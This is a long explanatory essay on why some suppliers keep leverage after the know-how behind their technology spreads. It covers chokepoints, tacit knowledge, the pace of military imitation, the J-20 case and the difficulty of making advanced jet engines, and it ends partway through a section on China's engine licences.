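# Technologies whose suppliers kept their leverage after the know-how spread

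## What is supply-side leverage, and why should spreading knowledge end it?

A few technologies still have only a handful of suppliers decades after their working principles appeared in textbooks. Only a few firms build the large jet engines that power airliners. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on computer chips, and China produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. Governments with authority over such suppliers can withhold the goods, or license them on conditions, to win concessions from those who depend on the goods.

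Supply-side leverage is the power to win concessions by granting or withholding something that others need and cannot soon replace. It is one form of economic pressure, which Debaere (2025) describes in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade and the New Geoeconomics* as inducing foreign actors to do what they would not otherwise do. Tariffs are another form, but they affect what a country wants to sell rather than what it needs to buy.

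People usually expect this power to fade. Once anyone can read how a thing works, somebody has a reason to make it, because the first supplier charges a high price, its customers dislike depending on it, and their governments will pay for a second source. Patents expire, engineers change jobs and rivals take the product apart. On this view, the first supplier has only a head start. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye made a similar forecast about the world economy. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) reports that Keohane and Nye granted that the United States looked like the hub of many international networks, but thought the imbalance would shrink as others filled in the missing connections.

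### Why a large market share is not enough

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control and that buyers cannot quickly bypass. The holder is the state or firm that controls it, and the target is the one that depends on it. The word first meant a physical passage such as a strait, and *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) still uses it that way, but most writers on economic coercion now apply it to finance, information and technology. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) counts a foreign-controlled channel as a chokepoint if a vital flow runs only through it, but not if the country can get the same thing through other channels.

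Keeping several sources of supply usually costs more than concentrating on one. A firm that buys from the cheapest source keeps the saving, but the whole country bears the risk of depending on it. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2020) base their account of what makes a technology strategic on side effects like this, which firms and armed forces will not handle well on their own. They treat dependence on others as one type.

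A supplier does not have to be large to have leverage, and size alone does not create it. Suppose one firm made nine-tenths of the world's paper clips and stopped selling to France. Other firms that bend wire would fill the gap within weeks, and the French government would concede nothing. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent, which reaches 10,000 when there is a single seller. United States antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, accepts the standard warning that a high score does not by itself prove market power, but argues that the score becomes informative when the analyst draws the market's boundary where substitution gets hard. That seems right, but the index still describes only one moment, so a market with a single seller scores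 10,000 whether a second maker is two years away or twenty.

Akimitsu also points out that an input such as a refined metal is often a tiny share of the finished product's cost, so even a steep price rise barely changes what the product costs. The greater threat is losing the supply, because the product can't be made without it, and the damage can be many times what the buyer used to pay for the input. Akimitsu cites a study by Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), which found that when natural disasters hit suppliers, their customers suffered large losses, concentrated where the input was specific and hard to replace.

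### Hirschman on unequal dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the founding account in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), where he separated two ways trade adds to a state's power. Barry Eichengreen, in a column carried by interest.co.nz, describes the first, the supply effect, as using trade to stockpile resources and steer transactions toward reliable partners, so that the country is harder to hurt. The second is the influence effect, in which trade itself becomes a means of pressure because either side can threaten to stop it.

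Stopping trade hurts both sides, so the influence effect depends on the difference between their losses. A country that would lose little can threaten to stop trading more readily than one that would lose a lot. For Hirschman, the size of each loss depends on how easily each country could find other sellers and buyers. A large state can create the imbalance on purpose by drawing smaller partners' trade toward itself and then exploiting their dependence. In *Beyond asymmetry*, a retrospective note first printed in 1978, Hirschman (2009) counts the book among the precursors of dependency theory, which traced the weakness of poorer countries to their economic ties with richer ones.

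Hirschman used recorded trade flows as a stand-in for substitution, and so did most of his successors. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) tries to improve on this with a model of eighty economies and fifty industries. It cuts the trade between one pair of countries at a time, lets buyers and sellers turn to their remaining partners, and computes what each side loses. In the median of all 3,160 pairs, one side bears 81% of the combined proportional loss. If trade between Canada and the United States stops, Canada loses 9.3% of its economic activity and the United States loses 1.0%. For China and the United States, the figures are 1.4% and 0.6%. The trade balance explains almost none of this asymmetry. The United States runs large deficits with China and is still the stronger party.

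The result supports Hirschman on how lopsided trade is, but it is a poor guide to chokepoints. The model treats goods from different sellers within an industry as interchangeable, and it assumes for every good that 30% of the trade lost on a severed link finds no replacement. When Bhattathiripad and Veetil varied that share, the balance of power hardly changed, but they varied it for all goods at once. The model therefore treats a machine with only one maker in the world like a shipment of ordinary circuit boards. In the model, Taiwan would lose 7.4% of its activity in a break with China, and China would lose 0.6%, so Taiwan appears much weaker even though its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. A country can have little power from its total trade and still have a lot from controlling one irreplaceable item.

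### Farrell and Newman on hubs

Farrell and Newman base their argument on the shape of networks rather than on market size or dependence between two countries. A network consists of nodes (banks, computers, firms) and the ties between them, and in most large networks a few nodes have far more ties than the rest. Newcomers prefer to connect to nodes that are already well connected. Many services become more useful as more people join, large operators have lower costs, and central actors learn more because more information passes through them. Businesses build these hubs to save money, and states then discover that they can use them.

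Farrell and Newman's main case is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016, it had around 11,000 member institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year, and banks that wanted to leave had no comparable alternative. A state with authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

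Besides authority over the hub, a state needs laws and agencies that can give the order. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but the European Union could direct it only when all member states agreed on formal sanctions, and then did so under American prodding. The United States collected vast amounts of intelligence from internet traffic crossing its territory, but it had no comparable legal means of making its internet companies cut other countries off. Commercial suppliers normally want to sell, so a government may get no leverage from a chokepoint on its soil unless it has an effective export control (a law that bans sales abroad or requires permission for them).

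Farrell and Newman argue, against Keohane and Nye, that hubs reinforce themselves and that imbalances can last. But they accept that some markets, such as oil, have no hub because they have too many sellers and buyers for a single point of control. They also argue that the structures are durable but not permanent, since states stay in them only as long as leaving would be worse for them than staying. For example, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips when Washington cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers.

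It's less clear how far the argument applies to manufactured goods. SWIFT keeps its members because each bank benefits from the others being there, but a jet engine doesn't burn less fuel because other airlines have bought the same type. Of the forces Farrell and Newman list, economies of scale and learning can plausibly protect a manufacturer, but the benefit of having other users mostly can't. They mention similar patterns in some global supply chains but leave the evidence to unpublished research. For physical technologies, then, their article explains well how a state uses a chokepoint to exert pressure, but it explains less well why nobody builds a second source.

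### A rough measure, with invented numbers

Both accounts come down to what a target would lose and for how long. A simple measure puts the two together:

Leverage ≈ yearly cost of denial × (years needed to replace the supply − years covered by stockpiles)

A supplier has no leverage if the target's stockpile lasts longer than it takes to replace the supply. Replacement time is counted from the day the supply stops, so work the target has already done shortens it.

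An imaginary country imports a component for its factories. Without it, the country would lose $10 billion of output a year. Building its own supply from nothing would take eight years, and its warehouses hold a one-year stock. The table varies these invented figures.

| Situation | Yearly cost of denial | Years to replace | Years of stock | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | $10bn | 8 | 1 | $70bn |
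| Home programme began three years before the ban | $10bn | 5 | 1 | $40bn |
| The same, with a second year of stock | $10bn | 5 | 2 | $30bn |
| No programme, but an inferior substitute prevents 60% of the loss | $4bn | 8 | 1 | $28bn |
| A rival foreign supplier can deliver within a year | $10bn | 1 | 1 | $0 |

When the target catches up faster, leverage falls by a larger fraction than the waiting time does. The three-year head start cuts the waiting time by three-eighths and the leverage by three-sevenths, because the stockpile covers the first year either way. The fourth row may matter most in practice. There, the holder has lost 60% of its leverage even though the target is no closer to matching the original component.

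The formula is crude. It assumes that supply stays at zero until the last day and then returns in full. If home production rose steadily from nothing at the end of the first year to full need at the end of the eighth, the loss in the first row would halve to $35 billion. The formula also leaves out the holder's own loss, which Hirschman weighed against the target's. Suppose the supplier earns $1 billion a year from this customer and would never win it back. Over twenty years the ban would cost the holder's side $20 billion, so a threat to impose it for a concession worth $5 billion is hard to believe. Both governments also have to guess how many years the target will need to replace the supply. A target that expects to need three years will refuse terms that a holder who expects ten considers generous.

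The same reasoning applies to agreements that offer access to a technology in return for restraint, such as a promise to forgo a weapon or accept inspections. Access is worth roughly as much to the target as the loss it would suffer without it, so the offer loses value each year as the target catches up, while the restraint is supposed to continue. An agreement that looks generous at signing can be worth almost nothing to the restrained party ten years later, unless the supplier keeps improving the technology and shares the newer versions too. The target also has to believe that access will last. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions, but in May 2018 the United States left the agreement and reimposed them, with penalties that also applied to foreign firms. A government that saw this will value the next offer less, and may build its own supply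 while the agreement is still in force.

### Four tests of survival

Whether a holder's leverage has outlasted the spread of knowledge depends on what one measures. Share of frontier supply is the portion of the most advanced version in current use that comes from the holder and from suppliers it can direct. It excludes older versions because counting them would hide a chokepoint that exists only for the most advanced one. Frontier lag is the time between the leader's first production use of a capability and the follower's. Production use excludes prototypes and press announcements, which tend to come years earlier. A follower can improve every year and still remain ten years behind if the leader improves at the same pace.

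The third test is the cost of denial, meaning what the target would lose each year without the supply. It can fall sharply while the first two measures stay the same, if the target finds that last decade's version is good enough. The fourth test is the concessions the holder won, meaning what the target did or stopped doing because the holder granted or withheld the good. Concessions are the most direct evidence of leverage, but they are also the hardest to interpret. A successful threat may never become public, and a ban that takes effect often means the threat has failed. Governments also change policy for their own reasons, so a concession that follows a cutoff is evidence of leverage only if there is some sign that the cutoff caused it.

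### Principles, designs and the ability to produce

People who expect published knowledge to end a supplier's leverage overlook the differences between principles, designs and the ability to produce. Principles explain why a device works. They spread through journals and lectures, and nobody can withdraw them. Designs specify a particular device's dimensions, materials, tolerances and software. Firms guard them, but they still spread abroad, usually with gaps, through licences, theft and dismantled products. The ability to produce means making the device repeatedly, at the required quality and at a bearable cost. It depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people and organisations have but cannot fully write down, and on complementary assets such as suppliers, test facilities and customers.

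These can spread decades apart, and the years in the formula run until the last of them arrives. Gallium is the simplest example of this gap. Akimitsu points out that it is present in ordinary aluminium ores in many countries. Supply is concentrated because one country built processing capacity and others did not. Publication helps a follower by removing the need to rediscover the science, but this saves little if the science was only a small part of the work.

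A target can also escape by developing a substitute for the restricted good instead of learning to make it. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables and planned to use them against its enemies. Farrell and Newman, drawing on the work of the historian Heidi Tworek, write that Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

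## Why can published knowledge fail to let others make the thing?

A factory in Hungary imported a machine for blowing electric light bulbs. The same model was working well in Germany, but the Hungarian operators spent a year without getting one good bulb out of it. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, watched them and describes the case in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). The operators had the finished machine and not just its design, but they lacked whatever the Germans had learned by running it.

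In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge by observing that people know more than they can tell. Cycling is one of his standard examples. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right. A physicist can give a formula for how sharply to turn them, but hardly any cyclist knows it, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off.

### The laser that nobody could build from print

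The sociologist Harry Collins studied the problem more systematically in *The TEA Set* (1974). The TEA laser is a carbon dioxide laser whose gas is at atmospheric pressure, which made it powerful and cheap. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970, and Collins interviewed British groups that tried to build their own. No group succeeded from written sources alone. The successful groups had all dealt directly with people who already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers. Go-betweens who knew about the laser but hadn't built one couldn't help, and even a successful builder's advice was sometimes not enough.

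Secrecy was partly to blame, since the laboratories building lasers were rivals and people answered questions without volunteering more. But builders also passed on details that neither side knew were important. For instance, the wire between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short, and a visitor who copied the layout of a working laser got this right before anyone understood why it mattered.

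Collins's sample was small, and within a few years the laser was no longer hard to get because companies were selling it. He found a longer delay in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after being struck, and for about twenty years no Western laboratory could repeat the result. A group in Glasgow repeated it after working alongside the Russians.

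### Could a state forget how to make a bomb?

For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers relied heavily on judgement, such as a sense of when to trust a computer simulation, which they had acquired over years of working beside older colleagues and seeing their own designs tested. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designing and testing stopped for long enough, this judgement would disappear with the people who had it. A later government could still build a bomb, but the work would be closer to reinventing it than copying it. They therefore questioned the common view that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented because the knowledge exists.

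The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from its spies, but did not test its own bomb until 1949, four years after the first American test. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, did not test one until 1952. It's hard to say how much of this delay came from a lack of skill, since both countries also had to build reactors and extract plutonium.

A later American case isolates the role of skill better. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) describes how the United States tried to remake Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads that it had last produced in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The effort succeeded only after ten years and more than $90 million. The United States owned every surviving document and no rival was withholding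 anything, so the ten years are a fair indication of how much the lost experience mattered.

### Small errors over many steps

A small difference in skill at each step can greatly reduce the output of a long process. Suppose a product passes through 500 steps, and a failure at any of them spoils it. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the yield (the share of good products) is 0.999^500, or about 61%. At 99% per step, the yield falls to about 0.7%.

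| Success at each step | Yield after 500 steps | Items started per good one |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% | 152 |
| 99.5% | 8% | 12 |
| 99.9% | 61% | 1.6 |
| 99.99% | 95% | 1.05 |

The maker at 99% also has much more trouble finding out what is wrong, so it learns less from each failure, although it has far more failures to study. Its average item has five faults, and only about 3% of its spoiled items have just one. If its engineers perfect one step, the yield rises by a hundredth of its former value, too little to notice among so much scrap. For the maker at 99.9%, about 77% of spoiled items have a single fault, so an engineer who takes one apart will usually find the cause.

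Real factories do somewhat better than this arithmetic suggests, because they inspect and repair, and because faults often cluster on the same items, which leaves more of the others sound. If the maker at 99% could catch and repair half of its faults, it would move to the second row and its yield would rise twelvefold, but only to 8%.

Small errors can ruin some products. Gilli and Gilli report that three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface of the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, could spoil its concealment from radar. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli describes errors that hardly anyone would think to warn against in a blueprint, such as rinsing new welds in water with too much chloroform in it.

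### What it costs to start late

Experience also makes production cheaper. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. Suppose the whole cost of making a unit of some product falls by 20% with each doubling, and the leader has made 1,024 units, or ten doublings, when a follower makes its first. The leader's latest unit costs 0.8^10, or 10.7%, of what its first did. If the follower's first unit costs as much as the leader's first did, it costs about nine times as much as the leader's latest.

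This gap closes faster than one might expect, provided the follower can sell what it makes. Suppose the first unit costs $100 and both firms now build 1,024 units. By the end, the follower's unit cost is about $10.70, 25% above the leader's $8.60. Over the whole run, the follower has spent about $16,100 and the leader about $9,700, so catching up costs about $6,400 in this example. The follower also has to find buyers for its early units, which are expensive and may be worse than the leader's. An airline that can buy elsewhere won't take them, but a state can order its air force to buy at home and so keep a producer going through early years when relying on private customers would have bankrupted it. If the leader has meanwhile moved on to a new design, though, the follower has reached low costs only on the old one.

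### Assets around the idea, and the ability to learn

Skill and low cost are not enough to succeed if nobody can service the product. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why inventors so often lose the profits to imitators. One of his cases is the British company EMI, which introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training, technical support and quick repairs, which EMI was badly placed to provide in the United States. General Electric already sold and serviced medical equipment there. EMI left the business within about eight years of its American launch.

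Teece called such things complementary assets. A newcomer can rent generic ones, such as an ordinary warehouse, but someone has to build specialised ones for the product. Complementary assets protect a holder only if it has them and the target would have to build its own. In EMI's case the followers had them, which helped the followers win, so Teece's argument is not a general reason to expect leaders to last, though it is sometimes taken as one.

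*Absorptive Capacity* (1990), by the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, explains why the same published result is worth more to one reader than to another. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it, and it depends mostly on what the firm already knows. By doing its own research, a firm gets results and also learns to understand other people's. Cohen and Levinthal found that American manufacturers tended to spend more on research where outside knowledge was harder to absorb, which would be surprising if reading published knowledge were enough to use it. They also warned that a firm that skips the early research can fall too far behind to notice, because it can't tell which new results matter and so sees no reason to invest later.

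### Has complexity made copying harder?

Scholars of international relations had generally assumed that a rising power benefits from coming late because it can copy what the leader paid to invent. Gilli and Gilli agree that this was true around 1900, but they use most of the mechanisms above to argue that weapons have since become so complex that most of the benefit has gone. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 carried 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 carried 5.6 million. Every added part can interfere with the others, so more of the work goes into systems integration, or making separately developed parts work together reliably.

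They argue that as a technology grows more complex, a follower needs more absorptive capacity, meaning the ability to use knowledge from outside, and that this capacity must be more specialised. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of first trying because it could use the tools and skills of carmaking, which no longer carry over. The know-how has also moved from individuals to organisations. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, and a defector from a project that large could bring only a fraction of what a copyist needs.

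They compare two attempts at imitation as evidence. In 1906, Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that outclassed every other afloat. Germany matched the British ships within three to five years, even though it had little more than ten years' experience of building modern warships and the head of its navy, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on the turbines they would need. Six inches of armour from the German steelmaker Krupp was about as effective as eight inches from a British firm. When the two fleets fought at Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit.

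China had far more outside help in its attempt to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Chinese hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters, and China obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. The basic physics was also public. Gilli and Gilli write in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that a Soviet physicist had explained in a 1962 paper how to reduce radar reflections. China's fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017 after about twenty years of work. Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22, with a shape that reflected more radar, faulty flight-control software and weak engines. It wasn't much cheaper either. They cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20 and $143 million for each F-22, which is a saving of 16% to 30%, though they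 give it as 14% to 20%.

They also ask how a follower with every advantage would do, using the United States itself as the example. The US Air Force stopped buying the F-22 in 2011, and a later study estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion. Much of that money would presumably go on new tooling and suppliers, so the estimate is better evidence for the importance of what Teece calls complementary assets than for lost skill.

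Another possible explanation is that China was slower than Germany because it started further back. Germany in 1906 had some of the best steelmakers and chemists in the world, while China in the 1990s was a poor country whose aircraft factories knew mainly Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Gilli and Gilli can answer with the example of Japan, which by 1913 was building battleships that were faster and heavier than Britain's. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan was among the world's technological leaders and had American help, yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much. This gives some support to complexity as the cause, but Japan also bought few aircraft, and a short production run is expensive however simple the product, because unit costs fall as a manufacturer gains experience.

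### Missiles, drones and the J-20 in 2026

Robert Farley, a scholar of military technology, raises a different objection in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He grants that stealth is hard to copy but argues that much of the spread that worries governments involves weapons that are easier to master. Many industrial countries can make cruise and ballistic missiles, and whether they do depends largely on their spending priorities. Farley observes that treaties against proliferation exist because the technical barriers are too low to prevent it. He also thinks Dreadnought is the wrong comparison for stealth, because the ship rearranged existing technology. He sees a better modern counterpart to Dreadnought in precision-guided munitions, which China seems to have mastered more effectively than stealth.

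The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that their theory concerns change over 150 years, and that Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its day. Its long-range fire control was only just emerging, and the F-22 could equally count as a rearrangement, since it improved on stealth and engine technology from earlier aircraft. This reply answers the point about Dreadnought fairly well but doesn't address the point about missiles, because a theory can be right about the most complex weapons and still explain little about the ones that spread.

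Drones show the danger of extending the argument too far. Mauro Gilli told Gady in 2019 that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded, and that drones were harder to build and easier to defeat than people had assumed. The next year, as Carnegie Mellon University recounts, Azerbaijan used imported Turkish drones and loitering munitions to neutralise much of Armenia's armour and artillery. Azerbaijan hadn't needed to learn how to build these weapons, which supports another of Farley's complaints, that Gilli and Gilli say too little about the arms trade. Ukrainian forces later turned cheap quadcopters and hobbyists' racing drones into weapons against Russia, and Ukraine now makes them itself.

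The J-20 tests their thesis more directly, and the aircraft has changed a good deal since they wrote. In *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, Bronk (2026) writes that the Chinese air force had around 50 relatively immature J-20s in 2020 and was adding about 20 a year. By late 2025, China was reportedly building about 120 a year of an upgraded version that Bronk calls technologically mature. Business Standard's *How many stealth jets does China really have?* (July 2026) gives an open-source estimate of around 500 delivered by mid-2026. That is more than twice the number of F-22s the United States ever bought, although the United States also flies the newer F-35. A second Chinese stealth fighter, the J-35, has entered service, and China has flown prototypes of at least two more advanced designs.

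Neither numbers nor public sources can establish how visible a J-20 is on radar. Li's *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth fighters* (2026) reports that Chinese state television now says domestic engines let the aircraft cruise faster than sound, but that claim comes from the manufacturer's own government. The American military at least takes the aircraft seriously. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) includes the judgement that the J-20 and the older J-16 "probably will challenge" American or allied forces in a conflict.

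The first J-20s came twelve years after the F-22, and a mature version took about twenty, compared with three to five years for the German battleships. On these two cases, imitation has become slower, as Gilli and Gilli claimed. The J-20's record is also consistent with their claim that China couldn't catch up at a fraction of the leader's time and cost, which didn't mean it was bound to fail. But Andrea Gilli also told Gady that the American defence industry would not lose its advantage any time soon, and that prediction now looks weaker. Bronk concludes that Chinese air power posed a fundamentally different level of threat to American dominance in 2025 than in 2020. He finds some of the most striking progress in missiles, where Farley had said the thesis was weakest.

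Stealth bombers still support this view. *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat*, an opinion article in Asia Times, noted in June 2025 that China had not put a stealth bomber into service. By the article's count, the American B-2 had entered service 27 years earlier. Part of the reason may be that China cared less about having one.

### Skill that can change hands

People carry tacit knowledge with them, and a follower with money can often bring those people in. Polanyi's Hungarian factory might have made good bulbs within weeks if a few German operators had come with the machine. Gilli and Gilli report that Russian specialists trained Chinese workers to assemble the Su-27 fighter, and Bronk attributes part of the improvement in Chinese pilots to former Western aircrew who went to teach them. Former ASML engineers have worked on chipmaking machines in China.

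Foreign investment can transfer skills on a larger scale than hiring. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony given in 2014 to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, traces the improved quality of Chinese manufacturing to skills transferred mostly through foreign companies that invested there. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, though it says the most advanced technology is hard to copy. Hiring works less well when a project's knowledge is spread over thousands of people, but the follower needs only enough experienced people to avoid the worst dead ends. Its own staff can learn the rest by trial and error.

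A holder can also lose what it knows. Andrea Gilli warned in the interview with Gady that organisations quickly lose experience they stop using, and Fogbank and the closed F-22 line suggest what it costs to recover it. A lead in tacit knowledge lasts only while someone keeps making the product, which requires customers. If the holder cuts off its largest customer, its own learning slows.

Tacit knowledge and the other mechanisms therefore delay a replacement but do not prevent one. They do not settle whether a follower will think a replacement is worth the expense and the wait, and they explain very little about a chokepoint such as gallium, where other countries did not build the plants.

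## Why do so few countries make advanced jet engines?

China could build the airframe of its J-20 stealth fighter before it could build a suitable engine, so the first J-20s entered service with Russian engines. China's C919 airliner still depends on the LEAP-1C, an engine from CFM International, a joint venture of GE Aerospace of the United States and Safran of France. In the May 2026 essay *Why Jet Engines Aren’t “Made In China”*, Aakash writes that four firms made the engines for most of the aircraft built in the past half-century: GE, Safran, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce.

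Jet engines used to be easier to copy. In 1946 Britain sold the Soviet Union some Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines, and within a few years Soviet factories were making a copy for the MiG-15 fighter. In the 1970s Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make the Spey, a more modern military engine. China hoped to be producing it in about ten years, but even with Rolls-Royce's help it took more than thirty-five. *Powering Proliferation* (Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues) dates the first home-grown engines from that production line to 2013.

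### How a turbofan works

Nearly all airliners and modern fighters use turbofans, in which a large fan at the front pushes air backwards. Some of that air enters the core, where a compressor squeezes it and a combustor burns fuel in it. The hot gas then spins turbines, which drive the compressor and the fan through shafts. The rest flows around the core, and the bypass ratio is the ratio of this flow to the flow through the core.

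A jet engine needs less fuel to produce the same thrust if it speeds up a large amount of air slightly rather than a small amount by a lot. Suppose an aircraft flies at 250 metres a second. An engine that takes in 100 kilograms of air a second and speeds it up by 500 metres a second produces 50 kilonewtons of thrust. An engine that takes in 1,000 kilograms a second and speeds it up by only 50 metres a second produces the same thrust. The first leaves 12.5 megawatts in the moving air, as much as it usefully delivers to the aircraft, while the second leaves 1.25 megawatts. Airliners therefore have wide fans and high bypass ratios. Fighters have low bypass ratios because a wide fan causes too much drag at supersonic speed.

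The other way to save fuel is to get more work out of the heat. In an ideal engine, compressing the air to 40 times its original pressure instead of 10 raises the share of heat that becomes work from 48% to 65%. But compression also heats the air, by more than 500 °C in the 40-fold case, and the combustor has to make it hotter still to add useful energy. Raising efficiency this way therefore exposes the turbine just behind the combustor to hotter gas.

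### Blades that work above their melting point

In a modern engine, the gas that reaches the first turbine can exceed 1,500 °C, while the nickel alloys in the turbine's blades melt at roughly 1,300 to 1,350 °C. As the turbine spins, each blade also pulls outwards with a force greater than the weight of a small car. According to Aakash, airlines expect blades to last up to 30,000 flying hours.

Patents and journals list the main ingredients of the alloys, including rhenium, a very rare metal that slows the stretching of hot metal under load. Aakash argues that the valuable secrets are the trace additions that prevent faults which appear only after long use. A rival can find these additions by analysing a blade, but learning what each one does, and how far its amount can vary, may take months of testing per change.

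Casting is harder to copy. Ordinary metal is a mass of small crystals, and a hot blade under load tends to crack along the boundaries between them. Pratt & Whitney solved this by growing each blade as a single crystal, and such blades entered airline service in 1982. The foundry draws the mould slowly out of a furnace so that the metal freezes from one end, and a corkscrew-shaped passage lets only one crystal grow through into the blade. Any textbook explains this process, but a foundry can't learn from it which of dozens of settings to change when stray crystals appear. Aakash puts the yield at 50% to 70% for established makers and "in the low tens" for a newcomer, without giving a source. At 60%, a foundry casts 1.7 blades for each good one, and at 15% it casts 6.7.

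The blades are hollow, too. Air from the compressor runs through winding channels inside them and escapes through tiny holes, forming a cooler film over the surface. The heat-transfer theory for these channels is public. To make the channels, the foundry pours metal around a brittle ceramic core and later dissolves the core with a caustic solution. If the core shifts by a fraction of a millimetre during the pour, one wall comes out too thin. Engineers can't just add more cooling air as a safety margin, because the engine burns fuel to compress it.

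A thin ceramic coating keeps the metal perhaps another 100 °C cooler. The recipe for the usual material, zirconia stabilised with the rare earth yttrium, has been public since the 1970s, but getting the coating to stick takes skill. Ceramic and metal expand by different amounts every time the engine warms up, and where the coating flakes off, the metal underneath overheats.

The blades slot into a heavy disc. An engine's casing can catch a broken blade but not a burst disc, so makers try to avoid weak spots by spraying molten alloy into fine powder, which keeps the mixture even, then pressing and forging it into shape. This method is also public, but a speck of contamination in the powder can start a crack years later. Pratt & Whitney, which has made such discs for decades, disclosed in 2023 that contaminated powder had got into parts for its latest airliner engine. The resulting inspections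 of hundreds of engines will go on for years, as Liu (2026) notes in *China must solve its jet engine puzzle to challenge Airbus, Boeing*.

### Why a working engine is still years from an airline

A maker has to show a civil regulator that its engine can take in birds, ice and water and either keep running or shut down safely. In one test, engineers blow off a fan blade at full speed, and the casing has to contain it. GE ran its GE9X, a recent engine for large airliners, for 5,000 hours and 8,000 simulated flights, according to Aakash, although it was developed from an earlier design. Even 5,000 hours is only a sixth of the time airlines expect a blade to last. Most countries accept the American and European regulators' decisions, so a maker without their approval has few export customers.

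Rare faults show up only in service. To be 95% confident that a fault occurs less than once in a million engine hours, a maker needs about three million hours without seeing it. The C919 fleet had 43 aircraft at the end of September, each flying an average of 6.5 hours a day, according to *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. If they all used a new domestic engine, they would log about 204,000 engine hours a year and take almost fifteen years to reach three million. The CFM56, the LEAP's predecessor, passed a billion hours in 2018, so CFM can already see patterns in wear that a newcomer will have to wait for.

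The way engine makers earn money adds another delay. Airlines run on thin margins and bargain hard, so makers commonly sell engines at about cost and earn their profit from repairs and spare parts. Suppose a new maker spends $5 billion on development, sells at cost, and earns $100 of maintenance profit for each hour an engine flies. At 2,400 hours a year, each engine brings in $240,000. With 2,000 engines in service from the start, enough for 1,000 airliners, the maker recovers its money in a little over ten years, or about 23 if it has to pay 8% interest. These invented figures are optimistic, since new engines need few repairs and no maker starts with 2,000 of them in service. A state that doesn't charge interest can wait much longer than a private investor, but it can't make foreign airlines buy the engine.

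Makers of military engines have an easier market than makers of civil ones. The air force often has no other supplier, and it can make up for short engine life with more frequent overhauls. Li Hanming, an aviation analyst cited in Dân trí's *Lo rủi ro từ nước ngoài, Trung Quốc tăng tốc chế tạo* (2026), points out that military engines fly less, burn more fuel and can accept more risk of failure, so firms experienced in making them still have a lot to learn about civil engines. But Gilli and Gilli wrote in The Diplomat that even a 0.1% chance of failure is too high for an engine in a single-engine fighter. If a fighter has two engines that each have that chance of failing, independently of each other, the chance of losing both is one in a million.

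### What China got from licences, Russia and spies

The Spey licence gave China tools and training for a British engine designed in the 1960s. Production was delayed partly because the engine was hard to make, and partly because China in 1976 was poor and barely out of the Cultural Revolution. By the time the engine was in production, it was badly out of date. A licence covers one design, and the licensor develops newer ones in the meantime.

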